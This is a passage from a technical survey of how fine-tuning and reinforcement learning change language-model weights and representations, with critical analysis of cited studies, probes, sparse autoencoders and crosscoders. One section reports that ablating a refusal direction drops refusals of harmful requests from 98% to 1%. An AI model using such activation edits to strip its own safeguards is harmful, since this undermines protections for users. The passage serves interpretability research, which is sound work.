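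The theorem doesn't limit the rotation when the strengths on either side of the cutoff are too close together. If they are 6.01 and 6.00, an update of 0.1 could turn the subspace by any amount, and a small angle would be more surprising. We then need a control to compare the angle with. One option is a random update with the same singular values as the real one but random input and output directions. Another is a supervised fine-tuning update, scaled down to the size of the reinforcement learning update. The scaling is needed because the two 14-billion-weight models had similar math scores, but their updates may differ in size. Neither control requires new training.

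Zhu, Cong and colleagues (2026) made this kind of comparison for singular values in *ISO*. A matrix with 1,500 rows and columns has 2.25 million weights but only 1,500 singular values, so a random update puts roughly 1/1,500 of its squared size, or about 2.6% of its size, into changing the singular values. The researchers divided the actual share of the squared size by the share expected from a random update, so a ratio of 1 means the two shares are equal.

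The average ratio for each type of matrix was between 1.02 and 1.35 for a long run of reinforcement learning, and between 89 and 1,364 for the preceding supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning therefore preserved the singular values no better than random noise of the same size would, while supervised fine-tuning changed them far more than the size of its weight change would predict. Weight decay may have contributed to this, since shrinking every weight by the same factor changes all the singular values without rotating the singular vectors.

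### Putting the old singular values back

In the same study, from July 2026, Zhu and colleagues tested whether the changes in singular values mattered for the model's new abilities. They took a model trained with reinforcement learning, kept its new directions, and put the base model's singular values back. The model kept most of its gain in reasoning. Combining the new singular values with the old directions didn't produce a comparable gain.

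The first result is less surprising than it sounds, because post-training changed the singular values by only about 0.01% of the size of the weights, or 3% of the size of the update. Restoring the original values left almost all of the update in place, and removing a random 3% of the update might have been just as harmless.

A training experiment gives better evidence: the researchers held the singular values fixed throughout reinforcement learning and trained only the directions. A 4-billion-weight model trained this way needed 260 updates to reach the accuracy that ordinary AdamW reached in 400, and after 400 updates it was 2.2 points ahead. Reinforcement learning can therefore improve a model a great deal without changing its singular values. Training only the singular values helped little, but it also adjusted far fewer numbers.

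### Leading directions shared across tasks

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Induces a Reusable Spectral Basis for Downstream Task Adaptation*, studied ordinary fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning. They found that the leading directions of language and vision models barely moved, especially in the early layers, while weaker channels moved more.

They also exchanged the top 30 directions between copies of BERT that they had fine-tuned on different language tasks. Performance hardly fell and sometimes rose, whereas inserting random directions in the same positions did serious damage. But the exchanged directions were nearly identical, so exchanging them was a much smaller change than inserting random ones. A fairer control would rotate each direction by the same small angle as the exchange did, but choose at random which way to rotate it.

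The copies all began as the same pretrained BERT, so the directions they share are inherited from it. These shared directions aren't evidence that separately pretrained models would learn the same ones.

Yu and colleagues found that the leading direction stayed stable mainly because the update was small relative to the original weights. The smaller the update, the less the direction turned. In some layers, the update's strongest channel was about as strong as the original matrix's, so size can't explain the stability there. The leading direction stayed in place in those layers because the update pointed the same way.

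The leading directions changed substantially when the researchers fine-tuned on random labels. They take this as evidence that the stability depends on the task being meaningful. But a network may need larger updates to memorize random labels, so this comparison needs to control for update size too.

Differences in update size may also explain why fine-tuning barely turned the leading directions here but turned them a lot in *The Path Not Taken*. Learning to classify sentences probably requires much smaller updates than learning to write long chains of reasoning.

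### Is the useful update inside or outside the leading directions?

*The Path Not Taken* concludes that reinforcement learning works outside the leading directions. *Spectral Rewiring for Exploration, Purification, and Model Merging* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) seems to conclude the opposite, that the part of the update that improves reasoning lies inside the pretrained model's subspace.

Their method takes the SVD of the update and keeps only its strongest channels, often the top 1%. It then keeps only the part of these channels that lies within the base model's leading input and output directions, and adds this to the base model. They tested one model with 1.5 billion weights on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a high school mathematics competition. The base model was correct on 31.7% of attempts. Reinforcement learning raised this to 40.3%, and adding only the reduced update to the base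 model raised it to 40.2%.

Saying that an update lies inside the pretrained subspace means little without a cutoff for which singular directions count. At one point, Zhang and colleagues define the subspace using all of a matrix's singular directions. In a square matrix with no zero singular values, these directions span the whole space, so every possible update lies inside it. The claim is only meaningful for the much smaller subspace that their algorithm uses.

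They also ran a control that kept the strongest 1% of the update but skipped the projection onto the base model's directions. These are the results for a 32-billion-weight model on AIME 2025:

| Model | Correct attempts | Problems solved at least once in 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 70.8% | 27 of 30 |
| After reinforcement learning | 75.8% | 27 of 30 |
| Top 1% of update, no projection | 75.5% | 26 of 30 |
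| Top 1% of update, projected | 75.2% | 28 of 30 |

Projection hardly affected the share of correct attempts. The projected model solved two more problems than the control, a difference too small to support a strong conclusion.

The 1.5-billion-weight model scored 40.2% with the base model's directions and 36.7% with random ones. This seems to favor the base model's directions, but the comparison is hard to trust because the random directions still gave an unexplained five-point gain over the base model's 31.7%. A random projection this narrow keeps only about 1% of the update's size, so the model should have scored close to the base model unless the researchers scaled the update back up.

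Projection helped most when the researchers merged a math model with a coding model. The merged model scored 43.4% on math with projection and 36.3% without it. (Both of the control's math scores are identical to those of a different merging method in another table, which may be a copying error.)

The method also worked less well after more training. For a model trained with over 4,000 steps of reinforcement learning, the projected update scored about 43% on AIME 2024, compared with about 52% for the full update. A 7-billion-weight base model that had not specialized in reasoning needed 30% of the channels instead of 1%.

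The two conclusions are compatible because most of an update's size can lie outside the leading directions while the small part inside is enough to raise accuracy. In a model for controlling robots, *ISO* found that the best reconstruction of the new weights using only the top 90% of the old input and output directions left a median of 87% of the change unexplained.

Much of that 87% may be due to the shapes of the matrices. If a matrix has 2,000 inputs and 11,000 outputs, the top 90% of its channels cover only 1,800 of the 11,000 output dimensions, so a random update would also lie mostly outside them. The test also measured only the size of the change, not its effect on performance.

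There may not be a single useful part of the weights to find. Yu and colleagues trained a language model by adjusting only its leading, middle or weakest channels, and performance differed only modestly between the three. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Steer, Steering to See*, found similar flexibility in activations. They froze a base model and trained one vector per layer to add to its activations, so that it would imitate a model trained with reinforcement learning. The first set of vectors reached 67.5% accuracy on a science test, and the eighth set, at right angles to all the previous ones, reached 62.0%.

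These vectors lay mostly outside the directions in which the activations varied most. When reinforcement learning pushed activations into those directions, training tended to collapse. This resembles the conclusion of *The Path Not Taken*, but the directions in which activations vary most are not necessarily the leading directions of any weight matrix.

LoRA freezes the original weights and trains a small addition, the product of two thin matrices. A variant, PiSSA, initializes this addition in the leading directions. Zhu and colleagues (2025) found that in reinforcement learning, PiSSA was no better than ordinary LoRA and often collapsed at high learning rates. So a finished update may contain a useful part in the leading directions even if training that starts there is unstable.

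A more direct test would split one update into the parts inside and outside the leading directions, add each part to the base model separately, and compare each with a random part of the same size.

### Does reinforcement learning find its main direction early?

Cai and colleagues (2025) kept only the strongest channel of each reinforcement learning update, scaled it up to the size of the full update, and added it to the base model. The resulting model averaged 99% of the fully trained model's accuracy. This is a ratio of accuracies, although they describe it as over 99% of the gain from training. If training raised accuracy from 70% to 80%, a model at 79.2% would have 99% of the final accuracy but only 92% of the gain.

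They also reported that this main direction "evolves linearly" and so can be predicted from early checkpoints. In May 2026, many of the same researchers seemed to find the opposite in *Learning to Foresee* (Cai, Cao and colleagues, 2026). They compared the main direction at the start of training with the one at the end. For reinforcement learning, the cosine similarity between the two was consistently low. For on-policy distillation, in which a teacher model guides a student on its own outputs, it reached 0.9 in some middle layers.

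The studies use different measures. In 2025, the researchers used a regression to predict each checkpoint's accuracy from its main output direction. Such a regression can fit well even if the direction changes. For example, if the direction turns from 0 to 40 to 80 degrees on a plane while accuracy rises from 30% to 40% to 50%, a regression on its two coordinates fits perfectly, but the cosine between the first and last directions is only 0.17.

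The regression also needs a null comparison. Its average R², a measure of fit for which 1 is perfect, was 0.914. But each direction consists of thousands of numbers, far more than the number of checkpoints. Even if the directions were unrelated random vectors, this type of regression would fit the accuracies almost perfectly when evaluated on the checkpoints used to fit it. The high R² is therefore almost no evidence that the direction is stable.

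Predicting later results is a harder test. The 2025 study extrapolated each matrix's final update from the first 40% of training. In one run, this raised average accuracy on six benchmarks from 46.3% to 53.3%, close to the fully trained model's 53.4%. In another, it raised accuracy from 45.3% to 49.4%, compared with 51.5% after full training. Extending the early direction was evidently useful, but that direction didn't have to match the final one.

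The low cosines in the 2026 study are more direct evidence about stability, because they show that reinforcement learning's main direction turned a long way during training. The early direction could still have been non-random, since two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.016 in magnitude, and a low cosine can be well above that. But the first update is tiny, so noise may largely determine its strongest channel.

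### Do unrelated networks share a weight subspace?

In *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis*, Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) make the much broader claim that networks with the same architecture tend to converge on the same small subspace of weights, largely regardless of their starting weights, data or task. This subspace would be common structure in the terms used so far.

They studied over 1,200 models, including 500 LoRA adapters for Mistral-7B, 500 vision transformers and 50 Llama models with 8 billion weights each. For each layer, they lined up the weights of all the models in a collection, subtracted the average, and looked for a few directions that captured most of the remaining variation. They found such directions in every large collection.

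How strongly this supports common structure depends on how many of the models were trained independently, because only those can test whether networks reach the same subspace from different starting weights. The 500 LoRA additions were not, since they all adapt the same pretrained Mistral model, which leaves at most about 700 of the 1,200 models. The paper describes the 50 Llama models as having different starting points, but pretraining that many models of that size would be extremely expensive, so most of them are probably fine-tuned versions of Meta's original. Other collections, including one of ResNet-50 image classifiers, did start from scratch.

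The method can also find a shared subspace that is just the base model. It subtracts one average per row or column, not the average value of each weight. If 50 models have slightly different versions of the same weight matrix, most of that matrix remains after the subtraction, and its leading directions appear in all 50. Kaushik and colleagues compare their results with what independent subspaces would produce, but this is the wrong baseline for models that share a base model. A better baseline would be 50 copies of the base model with random updates of realistic size.

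The study's mathematical analysis doesn't fill this gap. Its main theorem establishes how accurately one can estimate a shared subspace from a limited number of tasks but, as the researchers note, doesn't prove that a small shared subspace exists.

The directions in McCann's nine language models matched only after alignment, which is also evidence against exact agreement between independent runs. Image networks could naturally agree in their first layer because its inputs are the same pixels in every network, but deeper layers have no such fixed coordinates. The study is reasonable evidence that related models vary along a few directions, but much weaker evidence for a subspace shared by every network of a given architecture.

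### Freezing the leading directions

If the leading directions support a model's existing abilities, protecting them should reduce forgetting. Chavan, Sareen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Continual Learning*, tested this with a method called Subspace Tuning. At each step, it replaces the update ΔW with

(I − UₖUₖᵀ) ΔW (I − VₖVₖᵀ),

where Uₖ and Vₖ contain the leading k output and input directions, and I is the matrix that leaves everything unchanged. The right-hand factor stops the update from affecting inputs along the protected directions. The left-hand factor stops it from adding anything along the protected output directions. The leading channels therefore stay exactly the same.

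The researchers usually protected the top 99% of channels. In a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, this leaves 41 free directions on each side, so the update has 41 × 41 = 1,681 adjustable dimensions out of 16.8 million, or 0.01%. The restriction is looser in matrices that aren't square. In a matrix with 4,096 inputs and 12,288 outputs, about 0.7% of the dimensions remain free.

Adam's rescaling can turn a gradient with no component in the protected directions into an update that has one, so the result depends on whether the projection comes before or after Adam's step. To test this, Chavan and colleagues trained a small language model on eight examples for 60 steps and measured its prediction error on unrelated sentences. Ordinary training raised the error by 13.0. Projecting the gradient before Adam used it reduced the increase to 0.72, but 69% of the final change in the weights was still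 in protected directions. When they projected Adam's finished update instead, none of the change was in those directions, and the error rose by 0.13.

In the main experiments, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3 models on worked solutions in a new subject, then tested older abilities such as programming, school mathematics and following instructions. Ordinary fine-tuning on science reduced the average score for older abilities by 30 to 40 points at every size from 1.7 to 14 billion weights. With Subspace Tuning, the drop was smaller in larger models, and was about one point or less from 8 billion weights upward. Models trained with Subspace Tuning also learned the new subject better at every size.

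A fixed set of protected directions can still limit learning. When the researchers recalculated the leading directions every ten steps, the 8-billion-weight model matched ordinary fine-tuning on the new material across four subjects. Each recalculation protects the current weights, so the original directions can gradually drift. The version with recalculated directions lost about 3 to 5 more points on older abilities than the one with fixed directions.

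In models trained on two or three subjects in a row, Subspace Tuning preserved earlier skills as the models learned new ones. Ordinary fine-tuning eroded the earlier skills at each new stage.

These results show that a model can learn new material without changing its leading channels. They don't yet show that the choice of channels matters, because the method also restricts the update to a small fraction of the possible directions. Chavan and colleagues also tried keeping the model close to its starting point by penalizing changes to its output probabilities. A weak penalty didn't prevent forgetting, and a strong one limited learning without preserving the older abilities. A closer control would protect a random 99% of directions. If forgetting fell just as much, the amount of protection would matter more than which directions were protected.

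## Comparing internal representations before and after training

We can't infer from the size of a weight update how training changed the information a model computes. The same update can greatly change the model's response to one text and barely change its response to another. Researchers therefore also run the same texts through the model before and after training and compare the activations. Some use a linear probe to look for a property chosen in advance. Others use tools that search the activations for features without specifying them beforehand.

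### Testing an old probe on a new model

Suppose a developer has a probe that separates harmful requests from harmless ones in a base model, and wants to know whether post-training kept the direction that the probe reads. The transfer test has these steps:

1. Fit the probe on the earlier model and measure its accuracy on new examples.
2. Apply the same probe, with the same threshold, to the later model's activations at the same layer.
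3. Fit a fresh probe on the later model. If it does much better than the old one, the later model still carries the information but has moved it.
4. Fit another probe after shuffling the labels. It should score about 50% on new examples, and a higher score suggests a mistake, such as test examples that also appear in the training set.
5. Fit a probe on an untrained network with the same architecture. Its accuracy shows how much a probe can read without any learning by the network, perhaps because harmful requests simply contain different words.

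If the old probe does as well as the fresh one, and the probe on the untrained network does much worse, the later model kept something the earlier model had learned. If probes are as accurate on the untrained network as on the trained ones, we learn very little about training from the test.

### Why a probe can survive a rotation

Suppose the two classes form round clouds of points, with centers 6 standard deviations apart. A threshold halfway between them is 3 standard deviations from each center and classifies 99.9% of the points correctly. If training then turns the separating direction by 60 degrees, the centers are 3 standard deviations apart along the old probe's direction, because the cosine of 60 degrees is 0.5. A threshold halfway between them still classifies 93.3% of the points correctly.

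Accuracy falls more when the classes are harder to separate. If the centers start 2 standard deviations apart, the same rotation lowers accuracy from 84.1% to 69.1%. At 90 degrees, the old probe does no better than guessing in either case.

The angle between the separating directions before and after training can also overstate how much a probe degrades. Suppose the probe measures along (1, 0, 0), and the separating direction turns from (0.8, 0.6, 0) to (0.8, 0, 0.6). The direction has rotated by about 50 degrees, but its component along the probe is still 0.8 because the change was at right angles to the probe.

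The threshold can fail even if the direction survives. In the 60-degree example, suppose training also shifts every point by 1.5 standard deviations along the probe's direction. One class is then centered on the threshold, and the probe gets half of that class wrong. Many studies therefore report the AUC, which is the probability that a random example of one class scores higher than a random example of the other. Shifting every score by the same amount doesn't change the AUC, so a stable AUC doesn't guarantee the old threshold still works.

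### Probes for harmful requests

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, October 2026) applied the transfer test to four base models. Each had two successors: a chat model from its own developer and a reasoning model that DeepSeek made by distillation, using 800,000 examples prepared with its larger model R1.

Tsatsos trained the probes on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts in which harmful and harmless requests use the same alarming words. For example, "kill" appears in a request about how to kill a person and in one about how to kill a Python process. Tsatsos tested each probe on types of prompt left out of its training, and also measured how far the "safety direction" had turned. This direction runs from the average harmless prompt to the average harmful one.

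| Base model | Successor | Rotation | AUC, old probe on base | AUC, old probe on successor | AUC, fresh probe on successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Distilled | 34.9° | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Chat | 33.6° | 0.878 | 0.872 | 0.899 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Distilled | 35.1° | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Chat | 24.2° | 0.908 | 0.925 | 0.948 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Distilled | 31.2° | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 |
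| Qwen2.5-14B | Chat | 17.4° | 0.899 | 0.926 | 0.951 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Distilled | 30.5° | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Chat | 17.1° | 0.931 | 0.938 | 0.948 |

The old probes worked about as well on the successors as on the base models, and the size of the rotation didn't predict the change in AUC. Fresh probes did slightly better in all eight cases, so the old probes no longer captured some of the useful information.

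In the distilled models, the old probe kept between 88% and 98% of the separation a fresh probe achieved. The round-cloud calculation predicts only 82% to 86% for rotations of this size. Part of the rotation may have been at right angles to the probe, as in the three-number example, but the uncertainty in each model is too large to confirm this.

Tsatsos also compared the probes with a classifier that used only the text. On XSTest, this classifier had an AUC of 0.728, well below the probes. On a second set of prompts, from other sources, its AUC was 0.640, compared with 0.669 to 0.840 for the base-model probes. The old probes transferred to the successors on this set too, with AUC changes between −0.015 and +0.053. But for Llama, the probe was barely better than the text classifier, so it may have transferred mostly a sensitivity to wording.

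The thresholds transferred less well. On the second set, the probes wrongly flagged 29 to 42% of the harmless but alarming prompts when applied to the base models, and 38 to 68% when applied to the distilled models. A developer who reused an old probe would need to reset its threshold.

### How high is a high cosine?

Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016. This is because the squares of a direction's cosines with 4,096 perpendicular axes add up to 1, so they average 1/4,096, which is the square of 1/64, or about 0.016. Compared with that, a cosine of 0.1 between two models' directions looks like strong evidence that training preserved something.

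But real activations are less evenly spread. If they varied equally along only 100 of the 4,096 dimensions and hardly at all along the others, two unrelated directions from those activations would typically have a cosine of 0.1. The null comparison should therefore use directions from real activations.

A few very large coordinates can also dominate the result. When Tsatsos compared the safety directions of Qwen2.5-Math and its distilled successor in raw coordinates, the cosine ranged from 0.63 to 0.99, depending on which prompts were in the training set. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation in the base model kept the cosine steady at about 0.82.

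Even a cosine of 0.82 is hard to interpret without a control. Tsatsos built 38 control directions from labels unrelated to harm, such as whether a prompt began with "How". Most came from splitting the prompt types arbitrarily into two halves. Distillation rotated these directions about as much as it rotated the safety direction. The high cosine is therefore evidence that distillation preserved the activations in general, but not that it protected the representation of harm in particular.

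*Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) reported a much larger rotation between Qwen3-0.6B and a public checkpoint that had undergone reinforcement learning on math problems. The direction that separated math problems from factual questions had an average cosine of 0.45 between the two models, and 0.17 in the layer where it changed most. A new probe on the later model still separated the two kinds of prompt perfectly, with an AUC of 1.00, compared with 0.48 for a probe with shuffled labels.

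Nabi concludes that the information survived but its direction changed. However, a classifier that used only the words in the prompts reached an AUC of 0.99. A fresh probe would probably work on almost any network whose activations record which words are in the prompt, so its success is weak evidence that training preserved a distinction between reasoning and recall. Applying the old probe to the new model would be a better test. The old probe might still work: in the round-cloud example, it would be 91% accurate at a cosine of 0.45.

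The amount of change also seems to depend heavily on the training run. In a preliminary test of other models trained with reinforcement learning, Tsatsos found that each prompt's activations had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with the base model's. In the final layer of the models Nabi compared, the average was 0.49. Nabi didn't train the second model, so other differences between the checkpoints could also have contributed to the lower similarity.

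### Truthfulness stayed readable, but refusal changed

Post-training can preserve one direction and change another in the same model. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) found a truthfulness direction in Llama 3.1 8B by subtracting the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones. They did the same in two models fine-tuned from it, Tulu 3 (supervised fine-tuning only) and Llama Instruct (Meta's fully post-trained version).

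Probes from the base model scored within 4 percentage points of fresh probes on all six sets of statements, and slightly higher in 8 of the 12 comparisons. When Du and colleagues added the base model's direction to the later models' activations for a false statement, those models shifted toward answering "TRUE" about as much as they did with their own directions.

Refusal behaved differently. The researchers computed a direction from harmful and harmless requests in each model. They tested each direction on Llama Instruct by removing it from the activations while the model processed harmful requests and adding it for harmless ones.

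| Where the direction came from | Harmful requests refused after removing it | Harmless requests refused after adding it |
|---|---|---|
| No change to the model | 98% | 0% |
| Base model | 95% | 8% |
| Tulu 3 | 36% | 98% |
| Llama Instruct itself | 1% | 100% |

The base model's direction hardly affected refusals in Llama Instruct, but Tulu 3's had a large effect. Tulu 3 and Llama Instruct were post-trained separately from the same base model, so the two runs produced partly interchangeable refusal directions that the base model's direction couldn't replace.

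Du and colleagues conclude that refusal directions have limited transfer from base models to post-trained ones. But the amount of transfer varied, and adding the base model's direction to Tulu 3 made it refuse 85% of harmless requests. The low cosine similarities between the models' refusal directions are also hard to interpret. For each model, they chose the layer and token position where the direction worked best, and directions from different layers or positions could have a low cosine similarity even if training had changed nothing.

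This result is compatible with the successful transfer of Tsatsos's probes, because recognizing a harmful request and refusing it are different abilities. The base Llama model refused only 21% of harmful requests. Post-training could keep a direction that reflects the content of a request and add one that controls the response.

### Which layers change most?

Nabi found very little drift in the first layer and the most in the last. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (Billa, 2026) tested whether this pattern is general, using 240 fine-tuning runs on 15 language models with up to 6.9 billion weights.

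Billa recorded activations for 290 fixed inputs at seven depths, before and after fine-tuning, then rotated the new activations at each depth to match the old ones as closely as possible and measured the remaining difference. A pure rotation therefore counts as no change. In 189 of the 190 ordinary runs in the main experiment, the difference increased toward the output.

Later layers often receive larger updates, which could be the whole explanation. To test this, Billa repeated some runs, rescaling each layer's update after every step to 0.1% of the size of that layer's weights, so that every layer changed by the same relative amount.

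The result depended on the architecture. In three of the five models in this test, each block's attention layer feeds into its feedforward layer. In these models, layers nearer the output still changed more in 10 of 12 combinations of model and training task. In the other two models, the attention and feedforward layers process the same input in parallel, and the pattern held in only 2 of 8 combinations.

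This contrast didn't hold in larger models. In small models trained on ordinary text prediction with equal steps, the slope of the increase was 0.30 for OPT, which has sequential blocks, and zero for Pythia, which has parallel ones. In versions about ten times as large, the slopes were 0.10 for OPT and 0.27 for Pythia. The order reversed, though Billa describes the gap as narrowing.

A slope that remains after the control could still arise because each layer receives the changed outputs of the layers before it, so small differences may build up on the way to the output. One could separate this buildup from each layer's own change by feeding the old activations into one new layer at a time. Any difference in its output would then come from that layer alone.

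In GPT-2, 98% of the total change appeared at the last of the seven depths, compared with 41% in BERT-base. Some of this difference may come from the measurement, because very large coordinates can hide other changes in the middle of a network, and a final normalization step may then reveal them.

### Splitting activations into features

A probe can find only a property that a researcher has thought to test. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead learns a long list of possible features from the activations. This list, called a dictionary, usually has many more entries than the layer has activations. An SAE works like this:

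1. An encoder measures the activations along one direction per feature and sets weak or negative results to zero. The numbers that remain are the feature strengths.
2. A decoder multiplies each strength by the feature's own output direction and adds up the results to rebuild the activations.
3. Training reduces the reconstruction error and also limits how many features are active at once, often by penalizing the sum of their strengths.
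4. Researchers look at the texts that activate each feature most strongly, and try to describe what they have in common.

Suppose a layer has two activations and the dictionary has three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activations (3, 4) could be 3 times the first feature plus 4 times the second, for a total strength of 7. They could also be 5 times the third feature, for a total of 5. The penalty is lower for the second description, which uses only one feature.

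*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) used SAEs to look for changes that comparing raw activations might miss. Chopra fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B on several tasks and passed the activations from before and after training through the same SAE. After 2,000 examples of a task about logical relations between sentences, activations in a late layer still had a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the originals, but the similarity between their SAE feature strengths was only 0.56. In an early layer, the figures were 0.996 and 0.87.

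Both numbers can be right, because the raw cosine can stay high even when a feature disappears. For example, if the activations change from (10, 1) to (10, −1), the cosine between them is still 0.98 because the large first coordinate is the same. But a feature that measures the positive part of the second coordinate drops from 1 to 0.

Feature strengths can also exaggerate a change, because each feature has a cutoff and a tiny movement across it can switch the feature on or off. To interpret the 0.56, we would need to add random noise of the same size as the fine-tuning change to the original activations and measure how far the feature cosine falls. If it also fell to about 0.56, fine-tuning would have disturbed the features no more than random noise of that size does.

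A fixed dictionary also has no entries for features that fine-tuning created, so it can only describe the new activations in terms of the old features. Training a second SAE on the later model doesn't solve this, because the two dictionaries wouldn't share a list of features to compare.

### One dictionary for two models

A crosscoder gives several models or checkpoints one shared dictionary. To compare a base model with its chat version, researchers follow these steps:

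1. Run the same text through both models and record the activations of the same layer.
2. Use both sets of activations to calculate a single list of feature strengths.
3. Rebuild each model's activations from this list. Every feature has two output directions, one for the base model and one for the chat model.
4. Train the crosscoder to reduce both reconstruction errors while keeping few features active.
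5. Compare the lengths of each feature's two directions. Similar lengths suggest that both models have the feature. If the base direction has almost no length, the feature seems to be new in the chat model.

A crosscoder uses the same feature strengths for both models, so it can match a feature between them even if training has rotated it. A "shared" feature can therefore have a different direction in each model, and a probe fitted before training might fail to read it afterward.

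In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) used crosscoders to follow features through the pretraining of three language models with about 1 billion weights each. For Pythia, one crosscoder covered the checkpoints after 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens. By 4 billion tokens, the model chose a verb that agreed with its subject more than 90% of the time, and its accuracy hardly changed after that.

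To find the features that mattered for verb agreement, researchers estimated how much a model's preference for the correct verb would fall if they set each feature to zero. They then converted each feature's effects at three checkpoints into shares that add up to 1. A feature for the word ending "-ists" had shares of 0.45, 0.41 and 0.14, so it lost importance late in training. A feature for prepositions had shares of 0.00, 0.01 and 0.99, so it mattered almost only at the end.

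Features found early in training often responded to particular words or pieces of words. Those found later more often responded to grammatical categories, such as nouns formed from verbs. In BLOOM, a multilingual model, some features that had worked in one language were replaced by features that worked in several. These changes continued after accuracy had leveled off, so stable accuracy is poor evidence that a model's features have stopped changing.

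### Why old features can look new

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found that the usual way of training crosscoders exaggerates change. The penalty for each feature is

strength × (length of base direction + length of chat direction).

This causes two kinds of error. The first, which they call complete shrinkage, affects features that are weaker in the base model. Suppose a feature always has strength 1 when it is active, and that a perfect reconstruction needs a direction of length 1 in the chat model and 0.15 in the base model. If the crosscoder gives the base direction length d, that direction adds

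(0.15 − d)² + λd

to the loss, where λ sets how much the penalty counts. The best value of d is 0.15 − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 0.4, the best base direction has length zero and the best chat direction has length 0.8. The feature then seems to exist only in the chat model, although the base model has it too.

In the second kind of error, latent decoupling, the crosscoder represents one concept as two separate features. A concept that is equally strong in both models can have a single feature with a direction of length 1 in each model, for a penalty of 2, or one feature for the base model and another for the chat model, each with a penalty of 1. The total is 2 either way, so the penalty doesn't favor the correct description, the single shared feature. A researcher who saw the two-feature version would conclude that one feature had vanished and another had appeared.

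To detect both errors, Minder and colleagues take a feature that seems new and find the multiple of it that best fits the base model's activations. They do the same for the chat model, then divide the base model's multiple by the chat model's. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both. Applying this test separately to the part of the activations that the crosscoder rebuilt and the part it missed shows which error occurred.

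The recommended fix is BatchTopK, which replaces the penalty with a limit on the number of active features. Over a batch of text, it ranks features by how strongly they activate and how long their directions are, keeps the top ones (about 100 per token in these experiments) and sets the rest to zero. This removes the pressure that pushed short base directions toward zero. Listing a concept twice also uses two of the available places instead of one.

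On Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, the usual penalty produced 3,176 features that seemed to exist only in the chat model, and most of them failed the test. With BatchTopK, most of the apparently new features passed. They included features for false statements by the user, questions about the model's own emotions, and several kinds of request that the model refuses.

Minder and colleagues also checked whether these features affect what the chat model writes. They added the features to the base model's activations, passed the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and measured how far the predictions were from the chat model's. They tested the 3,176 features that BatchTopK ranked as most specific to chat. Near the start of a response, the top half of these features closed 50% of the gap and the bottom half closed 6%. With the usual penalty, the same ranking did not separate out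 the features that mattered.

The crosscoders that Bayazit and colleagues describe use the usual penalty, so some of the features that seem to appear or vanish during pretraining may be artifacts. For example, a feature for "man" had shares of 0.52, 0.01 and 0.46 at three checkpoints. Pythia may have stopped using this feature and later resumed, or the crosscoder may have given the same concept a different entry at the middle checkpoint.

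Crosscoders can also miss real changes, because a feature that helps reconstruct both models' activations lowers the loss more than one that helps reconstruct only one model's. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, found that crosscoders learned features exclusive to one model later than shared ones. Their solution reserves part of the dictionary for each model and uses those features to reconstruct only that model's activations.

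They tested this on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, of which 102 belonged to only one of two models. The reserved features found more of these 102 than an ordinary crosscoder did, but usually with more false alarms. That may be a good trade-off for a safety team looking for unexpected behavior. The method is less suitable for measuring how much training preserved, because some of the false alarms are shared concepts wrongly assigned to reserved features.

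### What these dictionaries miss

A dictionary never rebuilds the activations perfectly, and the part it misses can matter. In Minder and colleagues' experiment, all the crosscoder's features together closed 78% of the gap near the start of a response and 59% over the full response. Over the full response, the part of the chat activations that the crosscoder failed to rebuild closed slightly more of the gap than the part it rebuilt. Failing to find a new feature of some kind with a crosscoder is therefore weak evidence that training didn't create one.

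A crosscoder also can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that has started to respond to different texts. It calculates one strength for each feature, shared by both models, so it can't represent a feature that is active on a sentence in the chat model but not in the base model. If chat training makes an existing feature respond to a new kind of question, the crosscoder may list it as a new feature.

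Researchers can also easily mistake properties of the text for something the model learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models and on copies with random weights. They had a language model describe each feature and measured how well it could use the description to recognize the words that activated the feature. In the larger models, the descriptions worked about as well for the random copies as for the trained models.

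A network with random weights still responds to the same word in a similar way each time, which is enough for a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to find a feature for that word. When Heap and colleagues gave a word a new random embedding every time it appeared, the descriptions of the SAE's features did little better than chance.

Counting how many different tokens activated each feature still distinguished trained from random networks. In the random copies, most features responded to one or a few tokens at every depth. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range. A feature for a single word is therefore poor evidence of inherited learning, since almost any two networks that process the same text could share it. A feature for a broader category, such as the nouns formed from verbs in Pythia, is more convincing evidence.

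The dictionary may not need much training either. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested SAEs in which the encoder or the decoder kept its random starting weights. When probes could use five features at a time, these partly random SAEs did only 3 to 8% worse than fully trained ones. A dictionary can therefore perform well on standard tests even if many of its directions aren't features the model uses.

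### What similarity cannot show about causes

A network can keep a feature but lose the ability to use it. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (Masip, van de Ven and colleagues, 2026) describes this as readout misalignment. Suppose a feature has length 1 and the next layer reads it along the feature's own direction. If training rotates the feature by 60 degrees but doesn't adjust the next layer, that layer reads only half the original strength. A new probe trained after the rotation would fit the new direction and show that the information is intact.

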